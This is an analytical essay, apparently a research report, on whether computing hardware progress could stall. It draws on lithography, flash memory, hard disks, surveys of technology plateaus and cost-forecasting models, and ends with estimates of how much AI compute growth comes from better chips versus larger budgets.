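The table contains one real plateau, before 1945. Between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s, the cost of a calculation fell by only about 1 per cent a year, even though the industry was booming. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920. The kind of vacuum tube that later went into computers dates from 1906, and radio makers were using tubes by the million in the 1920s. So for more than thirty years, hardly anyone tried to calculate with a component that could make calculation thousands of times faster. Offices wanted machines to add columns of figures, and mechanical ones did that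 well enough. During the Second World War, armies needed to calculate artillery tables and break codes, and governments paid for the first electronic machines.

This plateau is the best support for the stall argument in computing's own history. Like the long plateau in car batteries, it happened because few customers wanted something better, which is not the case today. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. Kurzweil's chart instead shows performance per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, partly because his average includes the rapid gains of the 1940s.

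Nordhaus's data end in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they included new types of chip and cloud computing. The decline did not slow until the mid-2010s, about ten years after clock speeds levelled off.

### How chipmakers got past the limit of 193-nanometre light

By the early 2000s, the most advanced lithography machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The largest numerical aperture they reached in air was 0.93, so the smallest half-pitch they could print in one exposure was 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or 52 nanometres. The industry planned to move to 157-nanometre light, which would have reduced the smallest half-pitch to 42 nanometres.

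Ordinary lens materials absorb light of 157 nanometres, so engineers turned to calcium fluoride. *How immersion lithography saved Moore’s Law* (Hofman, 2023), on ASML's website, recounts that when they tested prototypes, they found that the crystal splits light into two slightly different paths and blurs the image. Better manufacturing could not remove this effect because it is a property of the crystal. In May 2003 Intel dropped the 157-nanometre machines. Companies had invested billions in them, according to *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* (Berniker, 2003).

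Chipmakers got past this plateau by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Light slows down in water, which shortens its wavelength. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at 193 nanometres, so the wavelength in water is 193 / 1.44, or 134 nanometres. Immersion therefore gave chipmakers a shorter wavelength than the 157-nanometre machines would have, and let them keep their existing light sources, masks and resists. The numerical aperture could now exceed 1 and eventually reached 1.35, which allowed a half-pitch of 36 nanometres.

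ASML turned immersion lithography into a product quickly. IBM had described the technique in the 1980s, but ASML began work on it after a conference in December 2001. A prototype printed its first images in autumn 2003, and volume production began in 2006. In between, engineers had to keep bubbles from spoiling the image and droplets from escaping onto the wafer, without slowing the machine down. They built a ring around the last lens to hold the water in place, which eventually let the wafer move three times as fast with a tenth of the defects.

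Chipmakers turned to multiple patterning to go below 36 nanometres. In double patterning, one mask prints every other line and a second mask fills in the lines between them. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are half as far apart. The second set of lines has to land exactly between the first, so accurate alignment became more important than a sharp image.

A variation avoids the alignment problem. Engineers print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two thin walls. Doing this twice gives four. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Now Packs 100 Million Transistors in Each Square Millimeter* reported that Intel used this quadruple patterning at its 10-nanometre node. Chipmakers ended up printing features a twentieth as wide as the light's wavelength. Flagello wrote that "nobody predicted this" in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*,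 a talk abstract from the research arm of Nikon, which makes lithography machines.

Density kept rising throughout. AnandTech's *Intel’s 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* lists Intel's figures as 1.45 million transistors per square millimetre in 2004, 44.7 million in 2014 and 100.8 million in 2019. Density therefore doubled every two years up to 2014 and every 4.3 years afterwards. The 2014 figure depends on how Intel counts. Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet* gives 37.5 million, which would make the later rate one doubling every 3.5 years. Intel's managers partly blamed the slowdown on multiple patterning, but TSMC reached a similar density a year earlier with the same kind of light, so the light did not make the delay unavoidable.

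This progress required extra work on every wafer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with the older light but nine with EUV. By one industry estimate, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, around when chipmakers began to depend on multiple patterning. Other costs were also rising, but the timing suggests that keeping density rising on schedule helped end the fall in cost.

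### Why EUV took 33 years

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first EUV images in 1986. According to *EUV Lithography*, an overview of the technology's history, their resolution was 4 micrometres, much coarser than what factories were already printing. In 1990 researchers at AT&T printed details of 50 nanometres. Kinoshita's audience doubted his result, and reviewers of an AT&T proposal told the American government that features of 0.1 micrometres "would never be needed".

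New methods were needed about fifteen years later, and chipmakers had prepared for that. Intel approved $200 million for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) research in 1992. When the American government stopped funding its EUV programme a few years later, Intel and its partners paid $250 million to keep the government laboratories working on it. Even so, in 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors, behind methods based on X-rays, electrons and ions.

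Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography arrived much later than forecast. Intel's consortium hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing*, from around that time, predicted EUV would arrive in 2009, or in 2012 if chipmakers adopted immersion lithography. Flagello recalls that EUV was supposed to print the 45-nanometre node. Yen, in *EUV lithography*, dates its first volume production to 2019, at the 7-nanometre node.

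EUV was hard because air and glass absorb the light, so the whole machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors. The German company Zeiss solved the mirror problem fairly early, though people had expected it to be the worst. The light source took much longer. A laser has to hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and engineers struggled for years to produce the 250 watts of light needed to expose 125 wafers an hour. A much slower machine would have cost too much per chip. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine in 2010, but customers then spent another nine years working on masks, resists, design software and the machine's productivity before they sold chips made with EUV (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*).

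Immersion and multiple patterning also made EUV less urgent. VerWey writes that by the early 2000s the success of the older light had reduced the pressure to finish EUV. Several researchers declared EUV a failure in 2005, and the American defence research agency DARPA ended its lithography programme that year after spending about $1 billion. ASML was short of cash by 2012, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put in $6 billion between them. It is hard to say how much sooner EUV would have arrived if chipmakers had lacked an alternative. They would surely have spent more on it, but more money could not have solved every problem with the light source.

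The 23-year development time given earlier starts with industrial research in the mid-1990s, while the 33-year figure starts with Kinoshita's images. Choosing an earlier start S lengthens the development time L by the same amount, so the formula S + L − E still gives a gap of seven years. Chipmakers used multiple patterning to cover that gap.

### Stacking flash memory

Flash memory keeps data when the power is off. Each cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons, and the number of trapped electrons changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. For years, makers increased capacity by shrinking the cells. SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, written around 2008, reports that flash chip density had been doubling every year and that memory prices typically fell by about 40 per cent a year.

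Planar flash memory cells stopped shrinking at about 15 nanometres in the mid-2010s. A cell that small holds on the order of a hundred electrons. Storing two bits requires four distinct levels of charge, so losing a few dozen electrons can change the data. Cells were also so close together that the charge in one affected its neighbours.

Toshiba described a replacement for flat memory cells in a 2007 paper. Engineers deposit a tall stack of alternating layers, etch narrow holes through the whole stack in one step, and line each hole with an electron-trapping film and a silicon channel. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. Samsung began mass production in 2013, shortly before flat cells reached their limit, so the replacement was already available when it was needed.

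| Year | Layers in a leading flash chip |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 24 |
| 2015 | 48 |
| 2018 | 96 |
| 2020 | 176 |
| 2022 | 232 |
| 2024 | 321 |

The number of layers in stacked chips has doubled about every three years. The first stacked chips used cells several times wider than those in the last flat chips, and these wider cells each held enough electrons to store three or four bits reliably.

The cost per bit kept falling, but more slowly. Solid-state drives cost very roughly 70 cents per gigabyte in shops in 2013 and 5 cents in 2023, a 14-fold drop, or about 23 per cent a year. At the earlier rate of 40 per cent a year, the price would have fallen 165-fold. Even the slower rate is a little overstated, because there was a glut of memory in 2023. Prices rose for a time in 2016 and 2017, partly because companies were converting their factories to the new method.

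Chipmakers now hope to stack logic too. In flash, one mask defines the holes for every layer of the stack, so most extra layers need no extra lithography. A processor's wiring, however, differs from place to place and from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own masks. The monolithic CFET also shares a mask between layers, but only two of them. Stacked logic would therefore save space, but it would reduce the cost per transistor much less than stacking did for flash.

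### The hard disk's lost decade

A hard disk stores data on spinning platters coated with magnetic grains less than 10 nanometres across. Each bit is a patch of a dozen or more grains magnetised in the same direction. Using fewer grains per bit makes the signal noisier, so smaller bits require smaller grains.

Heat limits how small the grains can be. A grain has to get over an energy barrier to reverse its direction, and the height of that barrier is K × V, where V is the grain's volume and K depends on the material. The average time before heat flips the grain is roughly

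10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV/kT)

where kT is the typical heat energy, as before. If the barrier is 60 times kT, this comes to 3.6 billion years. If engineers halve the volume and change nothing else, the barrier falls to 30 times kT and the grain flips after about three hours.

A material with a larger K would keep smaller grains stable, but writing to them would take a stronger magnetic field than the recording head can supply, because the metals in its tip can only be magnetised so far. In 2005 manufacturers began to make the bits point up and down instead of along the surface, which let the head apply a stronger field. That helped for about five years. A platter in a desktop drive held roughly 125 gigabytes in 2005 and 750 gigabytes in 2010, a rise of 43 per cent a year. By 2023 the best ordinary platters held 2.4 terabytes, a rise of only 9 per cent a year. If density had kept growing at even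 40 per cent a year, it would have increased 79-fold in those 13 years instead of 3.2-fold.

Engineers already knew of a solution, heat-assisted recording, in which a tiny laser in the head warms a spot on the disk to more than 400°C for about a nanosecond. The heat makes the grains easy to reverse, the head writes the bit, and the grains become stable again as they cool. Seagate demonstrated the method in 2002. In the early 2010s manufacturers expected to sell such drives around the middle of the decade, but Seagate didn't ship the first ones to selected customers until 2020, and it began volume shipments in 2024. One difficulty was the part that focuses the light onto a spot a few tens of nanometres wide. It gets very hot and has to survive for years only a few nanometres above the disk.

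In the meantime, manufacturers put more platters in each drive and filled the case with helium, which disturbs the platters less than air does. The largest ordinary drives grew from 3 terabytes with four platters in 2010 to 24 terabytes with ten in 2023, an increase of 17 per cent a year. But extra platters cost money, as do extra chips in a package. The price per gigabyte fell by a third or more each year before 2010, and by about 10 to 15 per cent a year afterwards.

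Hard disks are the closest that recent computing hardware has come to the predicted stall. Work on the new technology started in 2002 and took 22 years, and the old technology reached its limit around 2010, so the formula gives a gap of about 14 years. Most users hardly noticed, because flash replaced disks in laptops and phones. The switch to flash probably made the delay worse, since disk makers sold about 650 million drives in 2010 and about 120 million in 2023, leaving fewer customers to pay for the new technology. Silicon logic has no comparable rival that could take over its customers.

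### What predicts how fast a replacement wins

The best systematic study of such transitions, Adner and Kapoor's *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), covers all ten new types of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer features than the leading machine of its day, and customers knew about it and wanted that improvement. Yet some took over the market in two years, others took 11 years, and three never did.

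Adner and Kapoor explain the differences with two factors. The first is whether the new machine needs new complements, which are the other things a customer must have before the machine is useful, such as charging stations for an electric car. In lithography, these are mainly masks and resists. The second factor is how much the old technology can still improve.

They measured the need for complements by counting articles in the industry's main trade journal about mask and resist problems with each new machine. They treated a count above the average of 4.6 as a sign of a serious challenge. For the old technology, they compared the best machine on sale when its rival appeared with the best one sold later. They also interviewed 32 people from the industry. The table shows how many years each new machine took, from its first sale, to outsell the one it was replacing.

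| | Old technology had little room to improve | Old technology had much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New one could use existing complements** | "Creative destruction": 2, 2, 4 and 5 years | "Robust coexistence": 7 years |
| **New one needed new complements** | "Resilience illusion": never (two cases) | "Robust resilience": 11 years, 11 years and never |

Immersion took four years, because it worked with existing masks and resists and the dry machines could not be improved much further. The machines with 248-nanometre light, which went on sale in 1988, took longer. Existing resists did not react properly to the new wavelength, so chemists had to invent a different kind. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose rapidly as that number declined. Meanwhile, better masks improved the resolution of the older 365-nanometre machines from 500 nanometres to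 350, so the new machines had to outperform a technology that was still improving.

Older lithography technology often improved because its replacement was late. According to the industry's roadmap in 1991, 248-nanometre light would reach its limit in 1996, at features of 250 nanometres, and 193-nanometre machines would then take over. When problems with resists delayed those machines, companies moved research money back to the older light, and by 2001 they were using it to print 130-nanometre features. Adner and Kapoor call this a "last resort" extension. Work on a failed successor sometimes helped too, as when research on calcium fluoride for the 157-nanometre machines led to better lenses for the 193-nanometre ones.

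In a "resilience illusion", the dangerous category, the old technology keeps its customers only because the new one is not ready. Adner and Kapoor warn that an industry in this position may stagnate. They expected the new technology to win quickly once its complements arrived, but in lithography a third technology overtook both. X-ray and electron-beam machines went on sale in the 1970s to replace machines that focused light with mirrors, but they lacked suitable masks or resists. Machines with glass lenses then arrived and took the market within five years. Adner and Kapoor blame the failure of X-ray lithography largely on its missing complements, whereas Henderson put more weight on improvements in optical machines.

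Ten cases from one industry can't prove a general rule, and one of the four categories contains a single case. The two factors are also not independent, because Adner and Kapoor measured how much the old technology actually improved, and delays in the new one were a reason to improve it. *In with the New?*, a summary from Adner's employer, the Tuck School of Business, says that technologies in the "resilience illusion" category spread at an intermediate rate, but neither of the two in the lithography data ever became dominant.

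In a 2011 draft, Adner and Kapoor also placed a few other technologies in their table without measuring them. They expected flash and hard disks to coexist, and the two still do, with disks now mostly in data centres. They put fully electric cars in the slowest category.

### Where silicon and its candidates fit

Nobody has counted articles about the complementary technologies that silicon's possible successors still lack, so placing them in these categories is a matter of judgement. Silicon can still improve through stacked transistors (CFETs), backside power delivery and packaging. A new kind of transistor or circuit would mainly need complementary design tools, software, memory and cooling.

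| Candidate | Complements it can reuse | Complements it lacks | Category while silicon improves | Category once silicon stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D materials and carbon nanotubes | Software, memory, cooling, most design methods | Standard models for chip designers | Robust coexistence | Creative destruction |
| Reversible circuits | Memory, cooling | Design tools for reversible logic | Robust resilience | Resilience illusion |
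| Superconducting circuits | Few | Dense memory, refrigeration, design tools | Robust resilience | Resilience illusion |

The table excludes CFETs because they extend silicon. It also excludes photonic processors and quantum computers because they are more likely to work alongside silicon than to replace it.

On this reading, a long stall would occur only if silicon ran out of improvements and every candidate that can use today's software and design methods also failed. Computing would then depend on something like superconducting circuits, which lack most of the supporting technologies they need. If 2D transistors work, they could replace silicon quickly.

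Adner and Kapoor start counting at the first sale, but long delays often come before it. Heat-assisted drives plug into the same computers as ordinary ones and need almost no new complements, yet they took 18 years to go from a demonstration to the first customers. EUV took 24 years to go from Kinoshita's images to ASML's first pre-production machine. The main problems with 2D transistors, such as poor contacts and low yield, belong to this earlier stage, so the study can't be used to predict when these transistors will go on sale.

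imec expects 2D channels to enter its roadmap around 2041. If they then spread as fast as the lithography machines that could use existing complementary technology, they would overtake silicon in new advanced chips between about 2043 and 2048. A new channel material is a bigger change than most new lithography machines, so 2048 is more plausible than 2043. imec's 2041 date may also slip again.

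## Plateaus across many technologies

Electric cars and hard disks come up in this debate because they stalled, so they can't show how often technologies stall. Estimating that requires counting plateaus across many technologies. Several research groups have tried, with conflicting results. Studies that track the performance of the best device find long flat stretches, while studies that track costs find mostly steady improvement.

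### A survey of eleven technologies

The most direct count of plateaus is in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a short survey from a research group that studies the future of AI. It covers eleven measures of performance, such as the fuel efficiency of tractors and the land speed record. Jeffrey Heninger, the survey's main author, searched a graph of each measure for stretches where progress visibly stopped. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. These technologies therefore spent almost half their time on plateaus. The median plateau lasted 18 years, which is below the average because a few plateaus were very long.

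Superconductors had one plateau of 27 years, from 1988 to 2015. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose slowly from 4 kelvin in 1911 to 23 kelvin in 1973. In 1986 physicists discovered a new class of superconductors, ceramics containing copper and oxygen, and within two years the record passed 120 kelvin. It then rose very little until 2015, when a compound of hydrogen and sulphur reached 203 kelvin. But that compound superconducts only at about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, so it has no practical use. At ordinary pressure, the record was about 135 kelvin when the data series ended in 2020, only 8 per cent higher than in 1988. Thousands of physicists were looking for better superconductors throughout, so strong demand doesn't guarantee a quick breakthrough.

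The record for the most intense artificial light shows two plateaus. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) estimates that the record rose by about 0.4 per cent a year from antiquity to 1943. The 1943 advance came from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists needed very short flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded high explosives with argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 degrees. In one step, the record rose as much as it would have in a thousand years at the earlier rate.

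No brighter light source appeared for 17 years, until the first laser in 1960. A laser makes energised atoms give off light in step, so it can concentrate a very short pulse onto a tiny spot without being extremely hot. Charles Townes, one of its inventors, thought physicists could have built one by 1930 because they already understood the science. Few people had wanted more intense light for its own sake. In the 16 years after the first laser, lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold.

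The record then stopped rising for 19 years, from 1976 to 1995. Brighter pulses would have damaged the amplifiers. In 1985 physicists found they could stretch a pulse in time, amplify it while it was weak, and then compress it. This method, chirped-pulse amplification, probably ended the plateau, because the first laser to reach a million billion watts used it in 1996. The National Academies' *Opportunities in Intense Ultrafast Lasers* (2018) describes newer lasers that build on the same method.

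Bridges had a much longer plateau, which ended without a new principle. The Golden Gate Bridge set a record in 1937 with a main span of 1,280 metres. The Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York beat it by only 18 metres in 1964. The Humber Bridge in England reached 1,410 metres in 1981, and a Japanese bridge reached 1,991 metres in 1998. All four are suspension bridges. Engineers had to learn more about wind after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, but very long bridges also need a wide stretch of water and a government willing to pay.

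### What ended the plateaus

The survey doesn't record what ended each plateau, but the dates often match a known event. The table leaves out two plateaus in particle accelerator energy, where progress slowed but didn't stop. Some entries in the last column are judgements, especially those about power plants.

| Measure | Plateau began | Length in years | Probably ended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre capacity | 1985 | 5 | New principle: optical amplifiers |
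| Human altitude | 1935 | 16 | New principle: rocket planes |
| Light intensity | 1943 | 17 | New principle: lasers |
| Light intensity | 1976 | 19 | New principle: chirped-pulse amplification |
| Land speed | 1939 | 24 | New principle: jet-powered cars |
| Superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 | New principle: hydrogen compounds |
| Power plant efficiency | 1933 | 5 | Demand: recovery from the Depression |
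| Power plant efficiency | 1943 | 5 | Peace |
| Land speed | 1909 | 12 | Peace |
| Land speed | 1970 | 27 | Demand: money for a new attempt |
| Bridge span | 1937 | 45 | Demand for longer bridges |
| Height of structures | 1963 | 46 | Demand for a landmark in Dubai |
| Power plant efficiency | 1960 | 10 | Not ended by 1970 |
| Locomotive pulling force | 1955 | 10 | Unclear; the data stop in 1967 |
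| Tractor fuel efficiency | 1940 | 30 | Not ended by 1970 |
| Human altitude | 1970 | 53 | Not ended by 2023 |

Of the twelve plateaus that clearly ended, six did so because of a new principle. These six fit an idea from Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied some of the survey's data. Sahal argued that engineers improve a technology around a "technological guidepost", a basic design whose essential features stay the same. Progress stops when they have made the best possible version, and it resumes when a new guidepost appears. Heat-based light sources, for example, have hardly improved since the argon flash. The idea fits bridges less well, because the suspension bridge still had plenty of room to improve when its plateau began.

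AI Impacts lists other possible reasons for a plateau, including wartime changes in research, regulation, and cheap fuel, which gives farmers less reason to want efficient tractors. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how technologies influence one another, which also allows a plateau to end through a new technology or increased demand.

### Why the 21-year average is unreliable

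Eight of the survey's eleven series come from a project that looked for sudden jumps in technology, and such a search is likely to favour technologies with a flat stretch before or after the jump. The other three, on tractors, locomotives and power plants, come from Sahal's book. The eleven series are not a random sample of all technologies, and none of them measures computing.

Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. The shortest lasted five years, and briefer pauses are easy to miss on a graph that covers a century. Including them would lower the average plateau length.

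Another error makes the average too low. The survey counts unfinished plateaus as if they had ended when the data did. A standard correction divides the total number of years on a plateau by the number of plateaus that ended. For the table above, that is 351 / 12, or about 29 years, compared with 22 if all sixteen count as finished. The correction assumes that a plateau is equally likely to end in any year, which is doubtful. The survey also ends its land-speed series at the 1997 record, which still stood in 2023, so it leaves out another 26-year flat stretch.

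The plateaus aren't independent either. Six of the sixteen began between 1935 and 1943, when the Second World War was approaching or under way, so the table provides less evidence than sixteen independent cases would.

### Steps instead of S-curves

In a more systematic study in 2005, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether 14 technologies in four markets followed S-curves. Most didn't. Performance stayed flat for years, jumped, and then stayed flat again, so a technology that seemed to have reached the top of its S-curve might only have been between jumps. For example, gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps before a large improvement put them ahead again.

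Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year for technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. The model predicts how long each technology's performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be, based on its own history and the histories of the other technologies.

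To test the model, they hid the last five years of data for 25 technologies and tried to predict them. Using only past performance, Step And Wait's predictions were typically off by about 22 per cent. An exponential curve, the shape of Moore's law, was off by 57 per cent, and three kinds of S-curve by 31 to 36 per cent. Predicting no change was off by 27 per cent, less than any of the smooth curves. When they added facts such as a technology's age and number of competitors to the models, Step And Wait's error fell to about 14 per cent. On a different measure of error, however, it then only tied with the exponential curve and two of the S-curves.

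Sood and colleagues found much shorter plateaus than the AI Impacts survey did, partly because they counted any improvement, however small, as the end of a plateau. The median technology went about 4.5 years between improvements. Magnetic storage went just over a year, and incandescent bulbs almost 20. Only four of the 25 technologies averaged more than ten years. Newer technologies had shorter plateaus and larger jumps. Plateaus were longer in markets with more competing technologies, perhaps because research money was spread more thinly. If so, silicon's many possible successors could slow one another's progress.

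The newest evidence comes from *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), which used 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors. The study tracked features such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance when nearly the best product on sale (the 99th percentile) improved by more than 26 per cent from one observation to the next. For 29 hand-picked features, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. On average, the first year of an advance supplied 79 per cent of the improvement over three years, but this is less striking than it looks because each three-year window starts with a large jump by design. Across a wider set of 204 features, advances occurred in 11 per cent of the yearly observations, or about once every nine years.

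M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the jumps. When they gave their model twenty facts about the market, such as how many companies were competing and how fast ordinary products were improving, its predictions got worse. It therefore seems hard to predict when a plateau will end, at least from data of this kind.

### Costs that fall steadily

By contrast, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the unit costs of most technologies it studied fell roughly exponentially, meaning by a similar percentage each year. It covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It used cost because almost every product has a cost per unit, whereas no single number can describe the performance of something like a car or a computer. Computer hardware followed the same pattern, but its costs fell faster.

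They compared several formulas for predicting these costs. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The two worked almost equally well, for a reason Sahal had pointed out. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost also falls by about 7 per cent every year. Production grew exponentially in almost every case, so the two formulas are hard to tell apart from the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two formulas' forecasting errors were also highly correlated.

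The difference between the two formulas would matter in a stall. If Wright's law is right, heavy demand for chips should keep pushing their cost down, while a collapse in demand would slow progress. But neither formula has a term for a physical limit, and Kurzweil's equations don't either.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how reliable forecasts of technology costs are. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so forecasts are less certain for later years. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from many past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing them with what happened. The errors were about as large as the model predicted. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

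But they had first removed the technologies that weren't improving. Of 66 series, 13 showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including petrol, maize and nuclear power. The cost of American nuclear power roughly doubled or tripled. The price of coal has shown no overall trend in 150 years, a longer plateau than any in the AI Impacts survey. So costs fall steadily in about four-fifths of these technologies. Most of the rest are fuels, foods and basic chemicals, whose prices depend heavily on raw materials.

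Many of the series are also too short to show a long plateau. They often contain only 15 or 20 yearly values. Most of the improving technologies are chemicals, and the data for many of these end around 1972. A technology that improved for 15 years and then stalled for 30 could be classed here as improving.

Transistors show how badly the model can fail. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 38 years, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39 per cent a year. That is a yearly change of −0.50 in the logarithm, with a typical shock of 0.24. Over ten years the model therefore predicts a change of −5.0, or a 150-fold fall in cost. The uncertainty in that forecast is

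0.24 × √(10 + 10²/37) ≈ 0.86.

The 10 under the root comes from ten years of shocks, and the other term comes from uncertainty about the average rate. A decade with no fall in cost would be almost six standard deviations from the forecast, which should essentially never happen. Yet by the industry estimates described earlier, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. Those estimates are disputed, but even the marked slowdown that other data show would be unlikely under this model. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too rare and too small to make forecasting useless. That can be true of technologies in general without being true of transistors.

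### Why performance jumps and costs glide

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measure. A record changes only when somebody builds a better device, so its graph moves in steps. The cost of a product depends on many things, including materials, wages, machines and the size of the factory. If a product has twenty parts and each improves in a jump every five years, any one part goes years without improving. But some part improves about four times a year, so the product's cost falls fairly smoothly. Lithium-ion cells got cheaper in this way for decades after their basic design was settled.

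The best device may also matter little to most buyers. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that for a typical feature, only 1.5 per cent of the products in the catalogues came within 25 per cent of the best performance. Ordinary products can get cheaper or better for years while the best performance stays the same.

### Aircraft speed

Propeller planes got faster for over thirty years, and in 1939 a German Messerschmitt set a record of 755 kilometres per hour. Fifty years later, the record for a piston-engined propeller plane was 850 kilometres per hour, only 13 per cent higher.

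One limit was power. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube, so doubling an engine's power makes a plane only 26 per cent faster. The propeller was another limit. The tip of a blade moves forward with the plane and also moves in a circle. A propeller 3.4 metres across that turns 24 times a second has a tip speed of 256 metres per second from rotation alone. At 700 kilometres per hour, the plane adds a forward speed of 194 metres per second, so the tip moves through the air at

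√(256² + 194²) ≈ 321 metres per second.

At an altitude of 8,000 metres, sound travels at about 308 metres per second. Once a propeller's tips move faster than that, they create shock waves, and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power.

The jet engine removed both obstacles. It burns fuel in compressed air and pushes the plane forward with the exhaust, so it needs no propeller. It also produces far more power for its weight at high speed. A British jet set a record of 975 kilometres per hour in 1945, and an American spy plane reached 3,530 in 1976. By the definition used here, the jet engine was an enabling breakthrough for speed.

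The gap was short because engineers had started early. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, while propeller planes were still improving quickly, and jet fighters entered service in 1944. If we take 1939 as the end of progress with propellers, the formula S + L − E gives a gap of 1930 + 14 − 1939, or five years. The war also shortened the gap, because governments paid for jet engines long before any airline would have.

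Airliner cruising speeds rose until the late 1950s and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the last large piston-engined airliners at around 550. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly 900, and so do most long-distance airliners today. This plateau has lasted more than sixty years, longer than any in the AI Impacts survey, even though engineers knew how to build faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 kilometres per hour from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise.

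Airliner speeds levelled off around 1960, but flying still got much cheaper. New airliners used roughly half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre in the 2010s as in the late 1960s, and American fares per mile fell by about half after inflation in the three decades after 1980. Airliners therefore stopped improving if judged by speed but kept improving if judged by cost, and which measure matters depends on whether a passenger wants to arrive sooner or pay less.

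### A base rate for computing

Computers have also plateaued on one measure while improving on another. Clock speeds levelled off around 2004, and that plateau has lasted about as long as the average plateau in the AI Impacts survey. Meanwhile, the price-performance of AI chips recently grew by 49 per cent a year.

Transistor density describes the best chip anyone can make, so it is closer to the records in the survey than to the cost data. Seven of the sixteen plateaus in the table lasted more than 20 years, so a two-decade wait would be fairly ordinary if density stopped rising. Plateaus that ended through demand or peace are poor guides, since chip buyers already want better chips and will pay for them. The six that ended with a new principle lasted 5 to 27 years and averaged 18. The shortest was in optical fibre, where telephone companies were eager customers, but the longest was in superconductors,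 where researchers were eager too.

The cost studies suggest that a halt of several decades in price-performance improvement would be unusual. None of the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond removed was computer hardware. However, few of their series run long enough to show what happens to a fast-improving technology after it reaches a physical limit. Hard disks were among the fastest improvers in their data, with costs falling by 44 per cent a year, but disk prices later fell by only 10 to 15 per cent a year.

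The survey's seven in sixteen also isn't directly comparable with the 5 per cent for solar panels, because the survey measures how long plateaus last once they have begun, while the solar estimate includes the chance that no plateau begins. With only sixteen cases, changing a few of the technologies included could easily move the survey's share to a quarter or two-thirds. The base rate is strong enough to show that a 20-year plateau in density would not be extraordinary, but too weak to give a probability that computing as a whole will stall.

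## What AI progress would look like if chips stopped improving

Researchers have measured how AI progress depends on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. These measurements allow a more direct estimate of how much AI users would lose if chips stopped improving than counts of past plateaus, which don't show the size of the loss. Developers can get more compute by buying better chips or spending more money, and they can get better results from the same compute by improving their software.

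### Better chips and bigger budgets

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the price-performance of AI chips has recently risen 1.49-fold a year. The product of those two rates is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

Because growth factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. The share that comes from better chips is then

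log 1.35 / log 4 ≈ 0.30 / 1.39 ≈ 0.22,

or about a fifth. With Epoch AI's latest figures it is about a quarter. The rest comes from spending more, on more chips and longer training runs.

The share is already larger for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's sales data imply that spending on AI chips rose 1.56-fold, from about $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion a year later. Performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold over the same year, so better chips accounted for more than half of the growth in computing capacity sold. That improvement was unusually large because of the switch to Blackwell.

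| Case | Spending per year | Price-performance per year | Compute per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2.96× | 1.35× | 4× | 22% |
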